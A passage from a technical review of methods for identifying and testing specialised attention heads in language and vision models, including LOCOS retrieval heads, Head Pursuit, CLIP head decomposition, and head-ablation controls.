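Let *b_j* = *u_y* · *W_O v_j*, which is what the head would add to the correct logit per unit of attention to position *j*. If *b_j* has the same value *b* at every position, it comes out of both sums and leaves

$$C_t = b \left( M_{\text{in}} - \frac{L}{N-L} \, M_{\text{out}} \right)$$

where *M*_in and *M*_out are the head's total attention to the needle and to everything else. Under this condition LOCOS is an attention score multiplied by a constant. In the invented case, it is zero when the needle gets 10/1,010 of the attention, which is exactly its share of the text. The constant can still differ between heads, so the two rankings agree only if *b* is also similar from head to head.

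A head that copies does not quite satisfy the condition, because what it writes changes with the token it reads. Gema and colleagues use other assumptions to link LOCOS to Wu and colleagues' score. They assume that the head writes roughly the unembedding vector of the token it attends to, that different tokens have roughly orthogonal unembedding vectors, and that nearly all the attention falls on one position. Under these assumptions, LOCOS on a standard needle test is positive, to a first approximation, exactly when the head satisfies the two copying conditions. The two scores should therefore agree on literal copying and differ on cases like "Yuki".

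### Replacing the top heads

Gema and colleagues tested the ranking on six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters: three sizes of Qwen3, two of Gemma 3 and one of OLMo 3.1. They scored the heads on one set of NoLiMa trials, with contexts of 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, and measured the damage on 800 other trials.

They ablated each head by replacing its query vector at every position with the head's average query over 50 trials. The question then no longer affects where the head reads, and they report that its attention becomes approximately uniform. The value vectors and W_O are unchanged, so the head still produces an output, which is a blend of the whole context.

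They scored answers from 0 to 1 using ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that the output and the reference answer share, in order but with gaps allowed. Qwen3-8B scored 0.401 when intact, so it was already far from reliable on these questions. Replacing the top five LOCOS heads lowered the score to 0.321, while replacing the top five heads by the copying score barely changed it, at 0.406. Replacing 50 heads, out of more than a thousand, gave these results:

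| Ranking used to choose the 50 heads | ROUGE-L of Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|
| Copying score, computed on NoLiMa | 0.337 |
| Copying score, computed on the standard needle test | 0.292 |
| Attention with the LOCOS contrast | 0.148 |
| LOCOS | 0.000 |

The score stayed between 0.358 and 0.402 for every number of random heads tested. With 50 LOCOS heads, ROUGE-L also fell close to zero in four of the other five models, and to 0.077 in the fifth, Qwen3-32B.

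The random heads came from all layers, which makes them a weak control for some of these models. In Qwen3-8B, the ten highest-scoring groups of heads that share keys and values all lie in layers 29 to 34 of 36. A random selection would contain few heads from those layers, so it cannot show whether replacing any 50 heads from late layers would be just as harmful.

### How much the write adds

Unlike the copying score, LOCOS measures what a head writes and compares the needle with the rest of the text. To separate these two differences, Gema and colleagues built a control that keeps the comparison but uses the attention weight α in place of φ (third row of the table).

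On Qwen3-8B, ranking heads by the best copying score leaves ROUGE-L at 0.292. Adding the contrast to plain attention lowers it to 0.148, and including what each head writes lowers it to zero. The contrast alone therefore accounts for about half of the improvement, so the full gap overstates what the OV circuit contributes to the ranking.

Results on the other models were mixed. LOCOS did clearly better than the attention-only control on Qwen3-32B, where replacing its top 50 heads lowered ROUGE-L to 0.077, compared with 0.346 for the control. LOCOS also did better on Gemma-3-12B. The two rankings were about equal on Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3.1-32B. The control did better on Gemma-3-27B, where replacing its top 20 heads lowered ROUGE-L to 0.118, compared with 0.369 for LOCOS.

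One possible reason is that LOCOS counts only direct effects, a limitation that attention scores don't share. Gema and colleagues tested this on Gemma-3-27B by adding a tuned lens, which corrects for some of what later layers do. The correction closed much of the gap at 50 heads but made the top of the ranking worse, so the restriction to direct effects explains only part of the result. They conclude that in this model attention carries more causal information than any of the linear projections they tried.

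They therefore argue for LOCOS on grounds of reliability, since it was the only ranking they tested that caused a severe or total collapse in all six models. That is a fair reading of the results, but six models are a small sample for judging reliability, and the simpler score did better on one of them.

### Effects on other tasks

To test whether the LOCOS heads matter for every task, Gema and colleagues replaced them while the model answered questions that need nothing from the context: which country a city belongs to, 100 popular general-knowledge questions, and sums such as 47 + 23. Accuracy stayed near its normal level.

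The dissociation score is the relative drop in retrieval minus the relative drop on the other questions. For example, if ROUGE-L fell to zero and accuracy on the other questions fell from 0.80 to 0.76, the score would be 1 − 0.05 = 0.95. In every model, the peak dissociation score was higher for heads chosen by LOCOS than for heads chosen by the copying scores or at random.

These controls show that the model can still recall facts and add, but questions like "What is 47 + 23?" are short, while the NoLiMa prompts run to thousands of tokens. The controls therefore don't test whether the model can still handle a long text in ways other than retrieval, such as continuing a story in the same style. The ROUGE-L of zero doesn't settle this either, since the model could score zero with a fluent wrong name or with nonsense.

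The damage carried over to other long-context tasks. MuSiQue questions require facts from several paragraphs, and BABILong questions are about where an object is after a series of movements in a story full of distractions. Replacing the top 50 LOCOS heads in Qwen3-8B lowered accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong. Gema and colleagues had not used either benchmark to choose the heads.

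Testing six models on two benchmarks gave twelve comparisons. Ablating LOCOS heads lowered accuracy by at least 0.10 in eight of them, while ablating random heads kept accuracy within 0.05 of normal in eleven. But LOCOS heads were the most damaging choice in only six. On MuSiQue, ablating heads chosen by the copying score did more damage in both Gemma models and in OLMo. Gema and colleagues suggest that models use both literal and less literal copying to answer questions with several steps.

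Replacing the LOCOS heads also hurt the standard needle test in five of the six models, though less than it hurt NoLiMa, so the heads are not specific to non-literal retrieval. "Heads that help retrieve answers from long contexts" would be a more accurate label.

### The circularity objection

LOCOS selects heads because their output raises the logit of the correct answer, so disrupting them should lower that logit almost by definition. The collapse in ROUGE-L might then follow from how LOCOS selects heads, and would be weak evidence about retrieval.

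Gema and colleagues raise this objection and answer it by testing the heads at the bottom of the ranking. They say the heads with the most negative scores also contribute strongly to the correct answer, but from outside the needle. If any large contribution were enough to make a head important, replacing these heads should do as much harm as replacing the top-ranked ones. But when they replaced up to 50 of them, ROUGE-L stayed near its normal level in all six models.

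The reply is weaker than it looks, because a negative score doesn't necessarily mean that a head helps the answer by reading elsewhere. Gema and colleagues' derivation implies that a head that reads the needle and writes against the answer also scores below zero. If replacing such a head has any effect, it should help the model.

Because of the rescaling, a head at the bottom of the list is more likely to be of this second kind, which writes against the answer. In the invented case, such a head would reach a score of −1.25 by contributing −1.25 from the needle. A head that only helps the answer would need to contribute 125 from outside the needle to get the same score, which is about a hundred times what a top head contributes from inside it. The bottom 50 may therefore include many heads like the negative name-mover heads in GPT-2 small.

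The bottom 50 heads also may not contribute as much as the top 50. The scores are heavily skewed, with a few large positive scores and most near zero. Gema and colleagues describe the bottom heads' contributions as large in absolute terms, which would make the comparison with the top heads fair, but the distribution shows only that the bottom 50 scores are all negative.

The form of ablation also matters, because making a head's attention uniform can leave in place the contribution the test is supposed to remove. If a top head gives half its attention to a 10-token needle in 1,010 tokens, uniform attention cuts the needle's share from 0.5 to about 0.01 and removes nearly all of the head's contribution from the needle. But if a head already spreads its attention evenly and adds 5.0 to the answer from outside the needle, uniform attention changes almost nothing, and the head still adds about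 5.0.

The bottom-*k* result shows that replacing the 50 lowest-ranked heads is harmless, but the model might still depend on an equally large contribution to the answer from outside the needle. A direct test would choose heads with large positive contributions from outside the needle, match their total to that of the top heads, and subtract those contributions from the residual stream.

The transfer results answer the objection better. MuSiQue and BABILong have different texts, questions and answers, so a head that only happened to favour the NoLiMa names would not matter there. Part of the objection still stands, because the correct logit was bound to fall somewhat. The informative findings are how large the damage was compared with other rankings, and which tasks it spared.

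### Little overlap with activation patching

Activation patching provides an independent check because it does not depend on a projection. Gema and colleagues ran each model once with the needle intact and once with the needle removed or scrambled. They then copied one head's activation from the intact run into the damaged run and measured how far this raised the correct token relative to its strongest rival. Unlike LOCOS, this measurement includes effects that pass through later layers. It also takes roughly a hundred times as much computation, and they applied it to only two models.

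The two methods shared 2 of their top 10 heads in Qwen3-8B and 3 of 10 in Gemma-3-12B. This is well above chance, since two random lists of ten from more than a thousand heads would share about 0.1 heads on average. But a top-ten list of "the retrieval heads" would still contain mostly different heads depending on the method. Both methods mainly picked heads in late layers, which suggests that LOCOS doesn't favor those layers just because it measures direct effects.

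Different attention scores also select different heads. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) compares two scores, one that uses the position with the highest attention and a stricter one that uses attention from the answer back to the needle. Of the heads that either score selected, both selected only 22% in a Qwen model and 47% in an OLMo model. The same overlap between LOCOS and patching is 11% in Qwen3-8B and 18% in Gemma-3-12B. The comparison of attention scores was meant to check an effect concerning retrieval heads as a group. That effect kept its sign in both models under either score, so a finding about a group of heads can evidently hold even when many of the heads in it change.

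Some of the disagreement in Gemma-3-12B concerns heads in layer 0, which LOCOS ranks highly and patching does not. Gema and colleagues offer two explanations and cannot decide between them. Later layers may cancel what these heads write, so the projection records a contribution that never reaches the output. Alternatively, several heads may do the same job, so patching any one of them has little effect. Layer 0 heads cannot use the "Eiffel Tower" route, because no earlier head exists to move "Yuki" to the landmark. They can use only what is in each token's own embedding.

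Because the overlap is small, Gema and colleagues treat the top LOCOS heads as causal collectively rather than individually. The ablations support the collective claim, since Qwen3-8B scores zero on the NoLiMa questions once all 50 heads have lost their normal attention. The ablations don't show how many of the 50 are responsible, because a set of 30 essential heads and 20 irrelevant ones would give the same score.

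## Ranking heads by a concept across many prompts

Direct logit attribution and LOCOS both start from a correct answer. A researcher looking for heads whose output relates to countries, colours or insults has no single answer to project onto, since each prompt calls for a different word or for none of them. Averaging the logits of all the concept's words is one alternative, but in Mistral-7B it picked heads that mattered for trivia questions of every kind. Head Pursuit, a method by Basile and colleagues for finding specialised heads, instead scores each head by how much of its output, over a whole set of prompts, the concept's words can reproduce.

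### Matching pursuit on head outputs

Matching pursuit, a signal-processing method from 1993, approximates a signal by adding up a few items from a fixed dictionary. In Head Pursuit, the signal is a head's output and the dictionary is the set of unembedding vectors.

For each of *n* prompts, Basile and colleagues average the head's output over the prompt's tokens. They stack these averages into a matrix *H* with one row per prompt, then apply Simultaneous Orthogonal Matching Pursuit (SOMP), which chooses one set of tokens for all the prompts but weights them separately for each prompt.

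Write *rᵢ* for the part of row *i* that the chosen tokens do not yet explain. At the start this remainder is the whole row. Each round picks the token whose unembedding vector *u_j* lines up best with the remainders of all the prompts together:

$$p = \arg\max_j \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| u_j \cdot r_i \right|$$

SOMP adds that token to the chosen set *S* and refits every coefficient by least squares,

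$$W = \arg\min_{W} \left\| H - W D_S \right\|_F$$

where *D_S* contains the unembedding vectors of the chosen tokens and the norm is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The new remainder is *H* − *W D_S*, and the next round starts from there.

On a single prompt, the first round of SOMP is close to the logit lens. It computes the inner product of the head's output with every unembedding vector and picks the token with the largest, much like reading the top token off a logit-lens list. But SOMP compares absolute values, so it can choose a token that the head pushes strongly down, and its formula leaves out the learned gain of the final normalisation.

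Later rounds make the bigger difference. After refitting, the remainder is at right angles to every chosen token, so a near-duplicate of a chosen token has little left to explain. The logit lens has no refitting step. Basile and colleagues compared the two methods on four heads of Mistral-7B, using questions from the TriviaQA dataset. For the logit lens, they took the five tokens that appeared most often in the top five for individual questions.

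| Head (their label) | SOMP | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 18, head 27 ("Politics") | COVID, Soviet, Obama, Biden, Clinton | vaccine, Covid, pandemic, COVID, Soviet |
| Layer 24, head 20 ("Nationality") | British, American, European, German, English | American, Americans, California, America, American |
| Layer 25, head 14 ("Months") | December, July, April, October, February | Sunday, breakfast, Oct, October, February |
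| Layer 30, head 28 ("Numbers") | 9, 1, 3, 7, five | 8, u, u, n, 9 |

The SOMP lists are easier to label. But someone with only the logit-lens list for the first head would probably label it "Pandemic", so the label depends on the method as well as the head.

### From a word list to a ranking

To rank heads by a concept, Basile and colleagues run SOMP with a smaller dictionary containing only the concept's words, usually for 50 rounds. A head's score is the fraction of its variance that the result explains. Leaving aside whether to subtract the mean first, the score is

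$$\mathrm{score}(H) = 1 - \frac{\left\| H - W D_S \right\|_F^2}{\left\| H \right\|_F^2}$$

If the list has no more words than there are rounds, SOMP picks every word, and the order doesn't affect the score. The score is then the share of the head's squared output that lies in the space spanned by the concept's words.

Suppose a residual stream has three dimensions and a concept has two words, whose unembedding vectors are *e*₁ = (1, 0, 0) and *e*₂ = (0, 1, 0). Head A writes (3, 1, 0) on one prompt and (2, 0, 1) on another. In the first round, *e*₁ scores 3 + 2 = 5 and *e*₂ scores 1 + 0 = 1, so SOMP picks *e*₁. This leaves remainders of (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). In the second round, SOMP picks *e*₂, which leaves only the 1 in the third dimension on the second prompt. Head B writes (0, 1, 3) and (1, 0, 2) on the same prompts, mostly outside the concept.

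| | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| Total squared norm | 15 | 15 |
| Explained after one word | 13/15 | 1/15 |
| Explained after both words | 14/15 | 2/15 |
| Explained after both words, mean subtracted first | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The last row shows the scores after subtracting each head's average output, which leaves only what changes between prompts. These changes lie equally within the concept for both heads, so Head A's high uncentred score comes from what it writes on both prompts. A head that wrote the same list of country names whatever the question would also score highly on the uncentred measure, but its centred outputs would all be zero, leaving nothing to score. Basile and colleagues refer to variance, but their algorithm starts from the raw, uncentred outputs.

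Like a logit-lens list, the score also ignores the size of a head's output. It ignores sign too, so a head that always suppresses country names can rank as high as one that promotes them. The outputs are averaged over the question's tokens, so the score reflects what a head writes while the model processes the question, which may differ from what it writes when the model answers.

### Country names and toxic text

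Basile and colleagues tested the ranking by reversing the sign of the selected heads' outputs. For each test, they drew ten random sets of heads as controls. Each control set had the same number of heads in each layer as the selected set and shared no heads with it.

Just over 6% of TriviaQA's test questions have a country as the answer. Mistral-7B did noticeably worse on those questions once Basile and colleagues reversed at least eight of the top country heads (eight is 0.8% of the model's heads). Its performance on the other questions fell more gradually, and reversing the random sets had no significant effect. Some decline on the other questions is expected, since a question can involve a country without having one as its answer.

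The second test was harder because nobody has a complete list of toxic words. Basile and colleagues gave Mistral two sets of prompts that tend to draw out offensive text: RealToxicityPrompts, taken from the web, and Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity, written to provoke such text. Llama 3.1 extracted the offensive words from Mistral's responses to form the dictionary. A separate classifier counted toxic responses after the intervention. In this table, 1.00 is the count for the unaltered model.

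| Prompts | Heads reversed | SOMP | Logit lens | Random (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealToxicityPrompts | 8 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 1.02 |
| | 16 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| | 32 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 1.13 |
| Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity | 8 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| | 16 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| | 32 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.95 |

The selected heads clearly beat the random ones. Their lead over the logit lens is smaller and less consistent. The logit lens did slightly better with eight heads on the engineered prompts, and SOMP's largest lead over it was with 32 heads on the same prompts.

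Basile and colleagues also counted toxic words that they hadn't used to select the heads. With 32 heads reversed, those words fell to 0.72 of their normal frequency on the web prompts and 0.56 on the engineered ones, so the effect extends beyond the words used for selection. With eight heads reversed, the count on the web prompts didn't change. Neither measure tests whether the text still makes sense, and a classifier might well rate gibberish as harmless. The comparison with random sets of heads only partly addresses this problem, because the selected heads could be more disruptive in general.

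### What a reversed sign shows

Reversing a head changes the residual stream twice as much as removing it. If a head writes the vector *h*, removal changes the stream by −*h* and reversal changes it by −2*h*. Suppose the correct answer leads its rival by 1.5 logits and the head directly supplies 1.0 of that. Ignoring normalisation and later layers, removing the head leaves a lead of 0.5, so the model still answers correctly, while reversing it puts the correct answer 0.5 behind. A model can therefore fail this test on questions that it would answer correctly without the head.

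The country result shows that the eight heads have some control over Mistral's country answers, and more than they have over its other answers. This is useful to know for steering a model, and it is some evidence that the heads are specialised, but it doesn't show that Mistral needs them to name a country.

The intervention also reverses the head's entire output, including the part outside the concept's space. Later layers then process the altered stream, as Basile and colleagues note, so the damage may not pass through the country words at all. Reversing only the part inside that space would test the score more directly.

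### Images and captions

Basile and colleagues repeated the tests on models that take images as well as text. Their main example, LLaVA-NeXT-7B, is a version of Mistral-7B trained further to read the output of an image encoder. They averaged each head's output over the image patches and used the class names as the dictionary. The table gives classification accuracy after reversing 32 heads, as a share of normal accuracy.

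| Images | SOMP | Logit lens | Random (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.99 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.17 | 0.24 | 1.02 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.88 |
| Satellite images (EuroSAT) | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Aerial scenes (RESISC45) | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.93 |
| Textures (DTD) | 0.58 | 1.02 | 0.96 |

At this size, the logit lens does nearly as much damage as SOMP on four of the six datasets. SOMP's advantage is often larger in short lists. Reversing its top eight heads lowered accuracy on traffic signs to 0.01, compared with 0.48 for the logit lens's top eight.

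Heads chosen on one dataset also affected related ones. The two datasets of digits shared many heads, and reversing the heads chosen on either one hurt performance on traffic signs, many of which show numbers. Basile and colleagues take this as evidence that the heads recognise numbers. An equally good explanation is that the heads produce number words. The model had to reply with the exact class name, so it would also have failed if it recognised a 7 but could no longer produce "7".

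Reversing 32 random heads lowered accuracy more in models with fewer heads, where 32 is a larger share of the total. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it cut accuracy on traffic signs to 0.38. Reversing eight heads is a fairer test for that model. With eight random heads, accuracy stayed at 0.93 or above on every dataset. With the eight SOMP heads, it fell to 0.20 on handwritten digits but only to 0.92 on house numbers.

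Captions gave the clearest results. Reversing 16 colour heads in LLaVA-NeXT-7B cut the number of colour words in its captions to 18% of normal, and "a small dachshund wearing a pink sweater" became "a small dachshund wearing a sweater". Reversing the heads chosen for sentiment or quantity cut the matching words to 10%. Reversing heads chosen by the logit lens cut colour words only to 76%, and slightly increased sentiment and quantity words. With the SOMP heads reversed, caption quality, measured by similarity to human-written captions, stayed between 83% and 98% of normal.

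Multiplying the outputs of 32 heads by five had the opposite effect. Colour words rose to 2.4 times their normal number, sentiment words to 4.6 times and quantity words to 1.6 times. The extra quantity words didn't make the counting more accurate. With 16 quantity heads amplified, "Two women walking dogs on leashes" became "Three people walking two dogs on leashes".

A result from Gemma3-12B shows why the quality score is needed. Reversing 32 random heads cut colour words to 27% of normal, while reversing the 32 selected heads left them at 106%. The random reversal also cut caption quality to a quarter of normal, so colours disappeared along with most other useful content. The drop in colour words is therefore not good evidence that the random heads were the colour heads.

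### Dependence on the word list

Head Pursuit defines a concept by a list of words, and Basile and colleagues acknowledge that an incomplete or noisy list can bias the selection. In one case, Gemma3's tokenizer split some sentiment words into several tokens, and when the dictionary included those pieces, SOMP picked heads that specialise in writing single letters. Basile and colleagues fixed this by keeping only words that are one token long.

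The toxic list is less clearly defined. The instructions to Llama 3.1 include "failure", "wasted" and "vicious" among their examples of harmful words, though these are harmful only in context. A head could therefore get a high toxicity score by writing ordinary negative words.

Related words also share directions. Country names probably share many with the names of cities and languages, so a head that writes place names in general would score well on a list of countries. Scoring the same heads on a list of cities would distinguish such a head from one specific to countries. Scores for different concepts are still hard to compare because, until the 50-round limit is reached, adding words to a list can raise a head's score but never lower it.

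The keywords don't have to come from the test itself. For the image datasets, Basile and colleagues also tried keywords that another model had produced from the images without knowing the classes. Intervening on the heads chosen this way again disrupted classification.

### Describing CLIP's heads in sentences

Head Pursuit adapts an idea from work on CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI released in 2021. One network encodes images and the other encodes text, and training places images near their captions in a shared space. Any sentence therefore gives a direction along which researchers can measure an image, so they can describe a head in whole phrases instead of single tokens.

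Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, split CLIP's image vector into the direct contributions of its layers and heads. They first replaced the direct effects of all the MLP layers with their averages, which lowered the accuracy of one large version, ViT-L-14, only from 75.3% to 74.1%. Among the attention layers, only the last four mattered much, which left 64 heads to describe.

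Their algorithm, TEXTSPAN, takes a large pool of descriptions written by ChatGPT and looks for a small set *T* that explains as much as possible of the variation in a head's output:

$$V(T) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left\| \mathrm{Proj}_T \left( c_k - c_{\text{avg}} \right) \right\|^2$$

Here *c_k* is the head's contribution for image *k*, *c*_avg is its average over all *K* images, and Proj projects onto the span of the chosen descriptions. TEXTSPAN greedily picks the description whose inner product with the head's output varies most between images, removes that direction from the outputs and from the other descriptions, and repeats. Removing the direction serves the same purpose as SOMP's refitting. But this measure subtracts the average, so output that is the same for every image doesn't count toward it.

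Some of the resulting lists have a clear theme. One head's descriptions were all shapes: "A semicircular arch", "An isosceles triangle", "An oval", "Rectangular object" and "A sphere". Other lists could take more than one name. Gandelsman and colleagues labelled one head "Objects" when its top five descriptions were legs, a jacket, a helmet, a scarf and a table, though "Clothing" would have fitted four of them about as well. *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* (2024) later used ChatGPT to name heads in six CLIP models, giving it five hand-labelled heads as examples.

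Gandelsman and colleagues applied their labels to Waterbirds, a dataset in which the background is a misleading clue to the type of bird. Removing the heads they associated with the misleading clue raised accuracy on the worst-performing group of images from 48% to 73%. This improvement is more persuasive than a loss of accuracy would be, because general damage to a model rarely improves its accuracy on hard cases.

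### Dictionaries learned from the model

A fixed dictionary can be used to identify only the jobs that its words can express. It has no word for what a head does when it copies the previous token or tracks whether a bracket is open. The alternative is to learn the dictionary from the model's activations with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild each activation from a few directions chosen from a large set. Researchers call these directions features and name each one afterwards based on the texts where it is active.

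*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) applied this approach to all 144 heads of GPT-2 small. Each autoencoder covered a whole attention layer, and a feature's vector has a separate slice for each head. The length of a slice indicates how strongly that head is associated with the feature. For each head, the researchers took the ten features with the longest slices for that head and looked for a common theme.

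The themes agreed with earlier findings about several kinds of heads, including induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence, and heads that attend to the previous token. But all ten features shared a theme in only 14 of the 144 heads, and the researchers estimated that more than 90% of the heads do several unrelated jobs. They noted that even the 14 may have more than one role, because ten features is a small number and a head with one prominent role and several minor ones would look as if it had only the prominent one.

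A head can rank first for countries and still mostly do something else, because a ranking for one concept doesn't measure the head's other functions.

### Heads that read text in images

CLIP learned to recognize written words as well as objects, and the two abilities interfere. In an example from *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026), CLIP classifies a cat with the word "Goose" printed over it as a goose. Liu, Ye and colleagues looked for the heads responsible, using learned dictionaries in the last fifth of the model's layers.

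Liu and colleagues train a separate encoder for each head, rather than one for all the heads in a layer as in the GPT-2 study, so every feature belongs to one head. They score the features in two ways, and a head's score is the average over its features.

The Clarity Score uses CLIP's own image vectors to measure how similar a feature's most activating images are to one another. Images that activate a feature for Siamese cats look alike, but those that activate a feature for a certain string of letters have little in common except similar text, so a low score suggests that the feature responds to text. However, printed text also affects CLIP's vectors, which is the fault under study, so images with the same word on them might have similar vectors even if they are otherwise unrelated.

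The Text Attribution Score doesn't have this weakness. Liu and colleagues print text at a known place on an image and ask whether more attention to those patches would strengthen the feature. If *a_j* is the head's attention weight on patch *j* and *g_j* measures how well the patch's value vector matches the feature, the effect of a small increase in the attention score of patch *j* is

$$a_j \left( g_j - \sum_k a_k g_k \right)$$

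This is positive only when the patch matches the feature better than the head's current average does. The score compares the positive effects from patches with text to those from patches without text. In late layers, heads with low clarity tend to have high text attribution, so the two scores largely agree.

To test the selection, Liu and colleagues stopped the chosen heads from passing on information from image patches when CLIP forms its final vector. Averaged over five CLIP models, accuracy on one set of images with misleading text rose from 45.6% to 82.4% with heads chosen by clarity, and to 75.8% with heads chosen by text attribution. Average accuracy on ordinary images fell from 81.5% to 80.5% with the first set of heads and to 81.1% with the second. The largest model lost 2.9 points on ordinary images, but the loss fell to 0.4 points when they switched a head off only on images where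 its output was unusually large.

These results are good evidence that a limited set of heads carries most of the harmful influence of printed text, but they don't show that those heads only read. *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* (2026) found heads in Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about images, by testing which ones attend to text when the model transcribes it. When asked what animal was in a picture, the model used the same heads to attend to a mouse instead of the subtitles. Reading tasks alone could not have revealed this other use. The paper suggests the broader name "verbalization heads".

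### Evidence against specialised heads

Not every study finds specialised heads. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) concluded that the heads of ViT-B, a standard image classifier with 12 layers of 12 heads, are "minimally specialized".

They measured how much each number inside an attention layer contributes to the model's top prediction. Their method, Integrated Gradients, adds up the prediction's sensitivity to that number along a path from a blank input to the real one, so it includes effects that pass through later layers. Summing the contributions within each head gives 12 totals per layer for each image. Melander and colleagues then asked how unequal the totals are, using the Hoyer index:

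$$\mathrm{Hoyer}(x) = \frac{\sqrt{n} - \|x\|_1 / \|x\|_2}{\sqrt{n} - 1}$$

With *n* = 12, the index is 0 if all heads contribute equally and 1 if one head contributes everything. It would be 0.70 if three heads contributed equally and the other nine contributed nothing.

For comparison, they shuffled the numbers in the layer into 12 random groups and computed the same index. If heads were meaningful units, the real grouping should be much more unequal than the random one, but it was only slightly more unequal, by less than the normal variation between images. The individual numbers were much more unequal than the heads, with an index sometimes above 0.5. The important numbers are evidently scattered across the heads rather than concentrated in a few.

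This finding is compatible with the work on CLIP because the Hoyer index measures something different. It measures whether a few heads dominate the decision on a given image, while Head Pursuit and TEXTSPAN test whether a head writes about one kind of thing across many images. If one head in a layer always wrote the colour, another the shape, another the texture, and so on, and all contributed equally to every decision, each head would be perfectly specialised but the index would be 0. The index would be 1 if a single head made the entire contribution to the decision on every image, whatever the subject, even though that head would not specialise in anything.

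The studies also used different models. ViT-B learned to sort images into fixed classes, while CLIP learned to match images with sentences, a task that may favour separate heads for colour, place and number. Gandelsman and colleagues studied only the direct effects of CLIP's last four attention layers. Melander and colleagues covered every layer, and they caution that summing over image patches may not suit a vision transformer. Removing an entire attention layer from ViT-B reduced its performance by only about 10%, so there was little effect to divide among the heads.

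A third measure gives more favourable results. *Semantic Head Specialization Guides Hybrid ViT Attention for Multimodal LLMs* (2026) scores heads on a continuous scale by how far they separate an image's foreground from its background, and reports that this specialisation correlates with performance across architectures. A head could separate the two equally well for every class of object, so the finding is compatible with a low Hoyer index.

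The negative result is still a useful challenge, because random grouping tests whether heads are the right units to choose between, and a comparison with random heads does not. Basile and colleagues showed that their chosen heads affect a concept more than other heads do. One could test the choice of units by shuffling the numbers in each of Mistral's attention layers into random groups, scoring those groups for country names, and checking whether the best of them score as high as the best real heads.

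## Testing the selection by removing heads

If a head's projection onto the answer is large, removing the head should damage the behaviour. Researchers therefore test a short list of heads by removing them and measuring the effect on the behaviour. Their choice of prompts, controls, score and the value that replaces each head's output can lead to opposite conclusions about the same list.

### The pruning studies of 2019

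Kadem and Zheng trace the method to two papers. Michel and colleagues got their BERT result by setting each head's output to zero in turn and measuring the drop in accuracy, which takes one evaluation per head. Voita and colleagues gave each head a learnable mask that could switch it off, and trained the model with a penalty that encouraged it to use fewer heads. They too found that a model could do without most of its heads.

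This was the first evidence that many heads can be removed, but the two methods support different conclusions. A model trained with the masks in place can adapt to losing heads, so masking shows that a model can learn to work with few heads. Zeroing a head in an already trained model shows how much that model relies on it.

The findings also make random heads a weak control. If most heads are dispensable, removing ten at random will usually do little harm. A selected set can then look well chosen merely because it contains a few heads that matter for everything the model does.

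### The procedure

A removal test that guards against this has five steps:

1. Score the heads on one sample of prompts and freeze the ranking.
2. Remove the top one, two, five, ten and more heads on prompts that played no part in the ranking.
3. Plot the damage against the number of heads removed.
4. Repeat with many random sets that have the same number of heads in each layer.
5. Make the same removals on tasks that the heads should not affect.

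Fresh prompts are necessary because the highest scores in any noisy ranking are partly due to luck. If none of a model's 1,000 heads affects a behaviour, and noise gives their scores a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest score will still be about 0.32. That head's expected score on fresh prompts is zero.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, provides separate prompts for finding the important components, tuning the method and testing. For the "Mary and John" task, it also has a private test set with names and objects that appear nowhere in the public data. The multiple-choice task is much smaller, with 110 training questions and 50 in each test set. An accuracy of 80% on 50 questions has a standard error of almost 6 percentage points, so a modest drop in accuracy after removing heads would be hard to detect.

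Another check is to resample the prompts used for selection. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes an entry by Nikankin and colleagues that did this for connections between components. They dropped connections that helped the task in one resample and hurt it in another. The same check would work for a list of heads.

Plotting the whole curve stops a researcher from choosing the cutoff that looks best. Statistical significance is a poor substitute for a cutoff because it can leave too many heads. Rai and Ganguly (2026), in *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, removed each of the 16 heads in a small transformer that recognises jets of particles from top quarks. Across five separately trained copies, 12 heads had an effect of more than two standard deviations, so selecting every significant head would have ruled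 out only four.

### Random sets as a control

Rai and Ganguly kept the six heads with the largest effects, removed all the others, and did the same with 200 random sets of six. This test removes the unselected heads instead of the selected ones, but the same lesson about controls applies. They scored each set by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random top-quark jet above a random background jet. The selected heads scored 0.953. The random sets averaged 0.869, with a standard deviation of 0.125, and eight of them scored at least as high as the selected heads.

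With a spread that wide, a comparison with one random set could have made the selection look either excellent or useless. Compared with 200 random sets, it ranks at the 96th percentile, which is good but not exceptional. The number of random sets also limits how strong the evidence can be. A selection that is no better than random has a 1 in 11 chance of beating all of 10 random sets, and a 1 in 201 chance of beating all of 200.

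Rai and Ganguly did not match their random sets to the chosen heads by layer. Of their six heads, two are in the first layer, three in the second and one in the fourth. Only 96 sets of six have that distribution, so they could have tested every one. They also chose the heads using jets from the test set, though with 16 heads and thousands of jets, there is only a small risk that the chosen heads did well by luck.

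Control heads from the same layers don't rule out the possibility that the selected heads are simply more active than others in those layers. Heads selected for a different behaviour are a stricter control. Gema and colleagues used the lowest-ranked LOCOS heads as another control.

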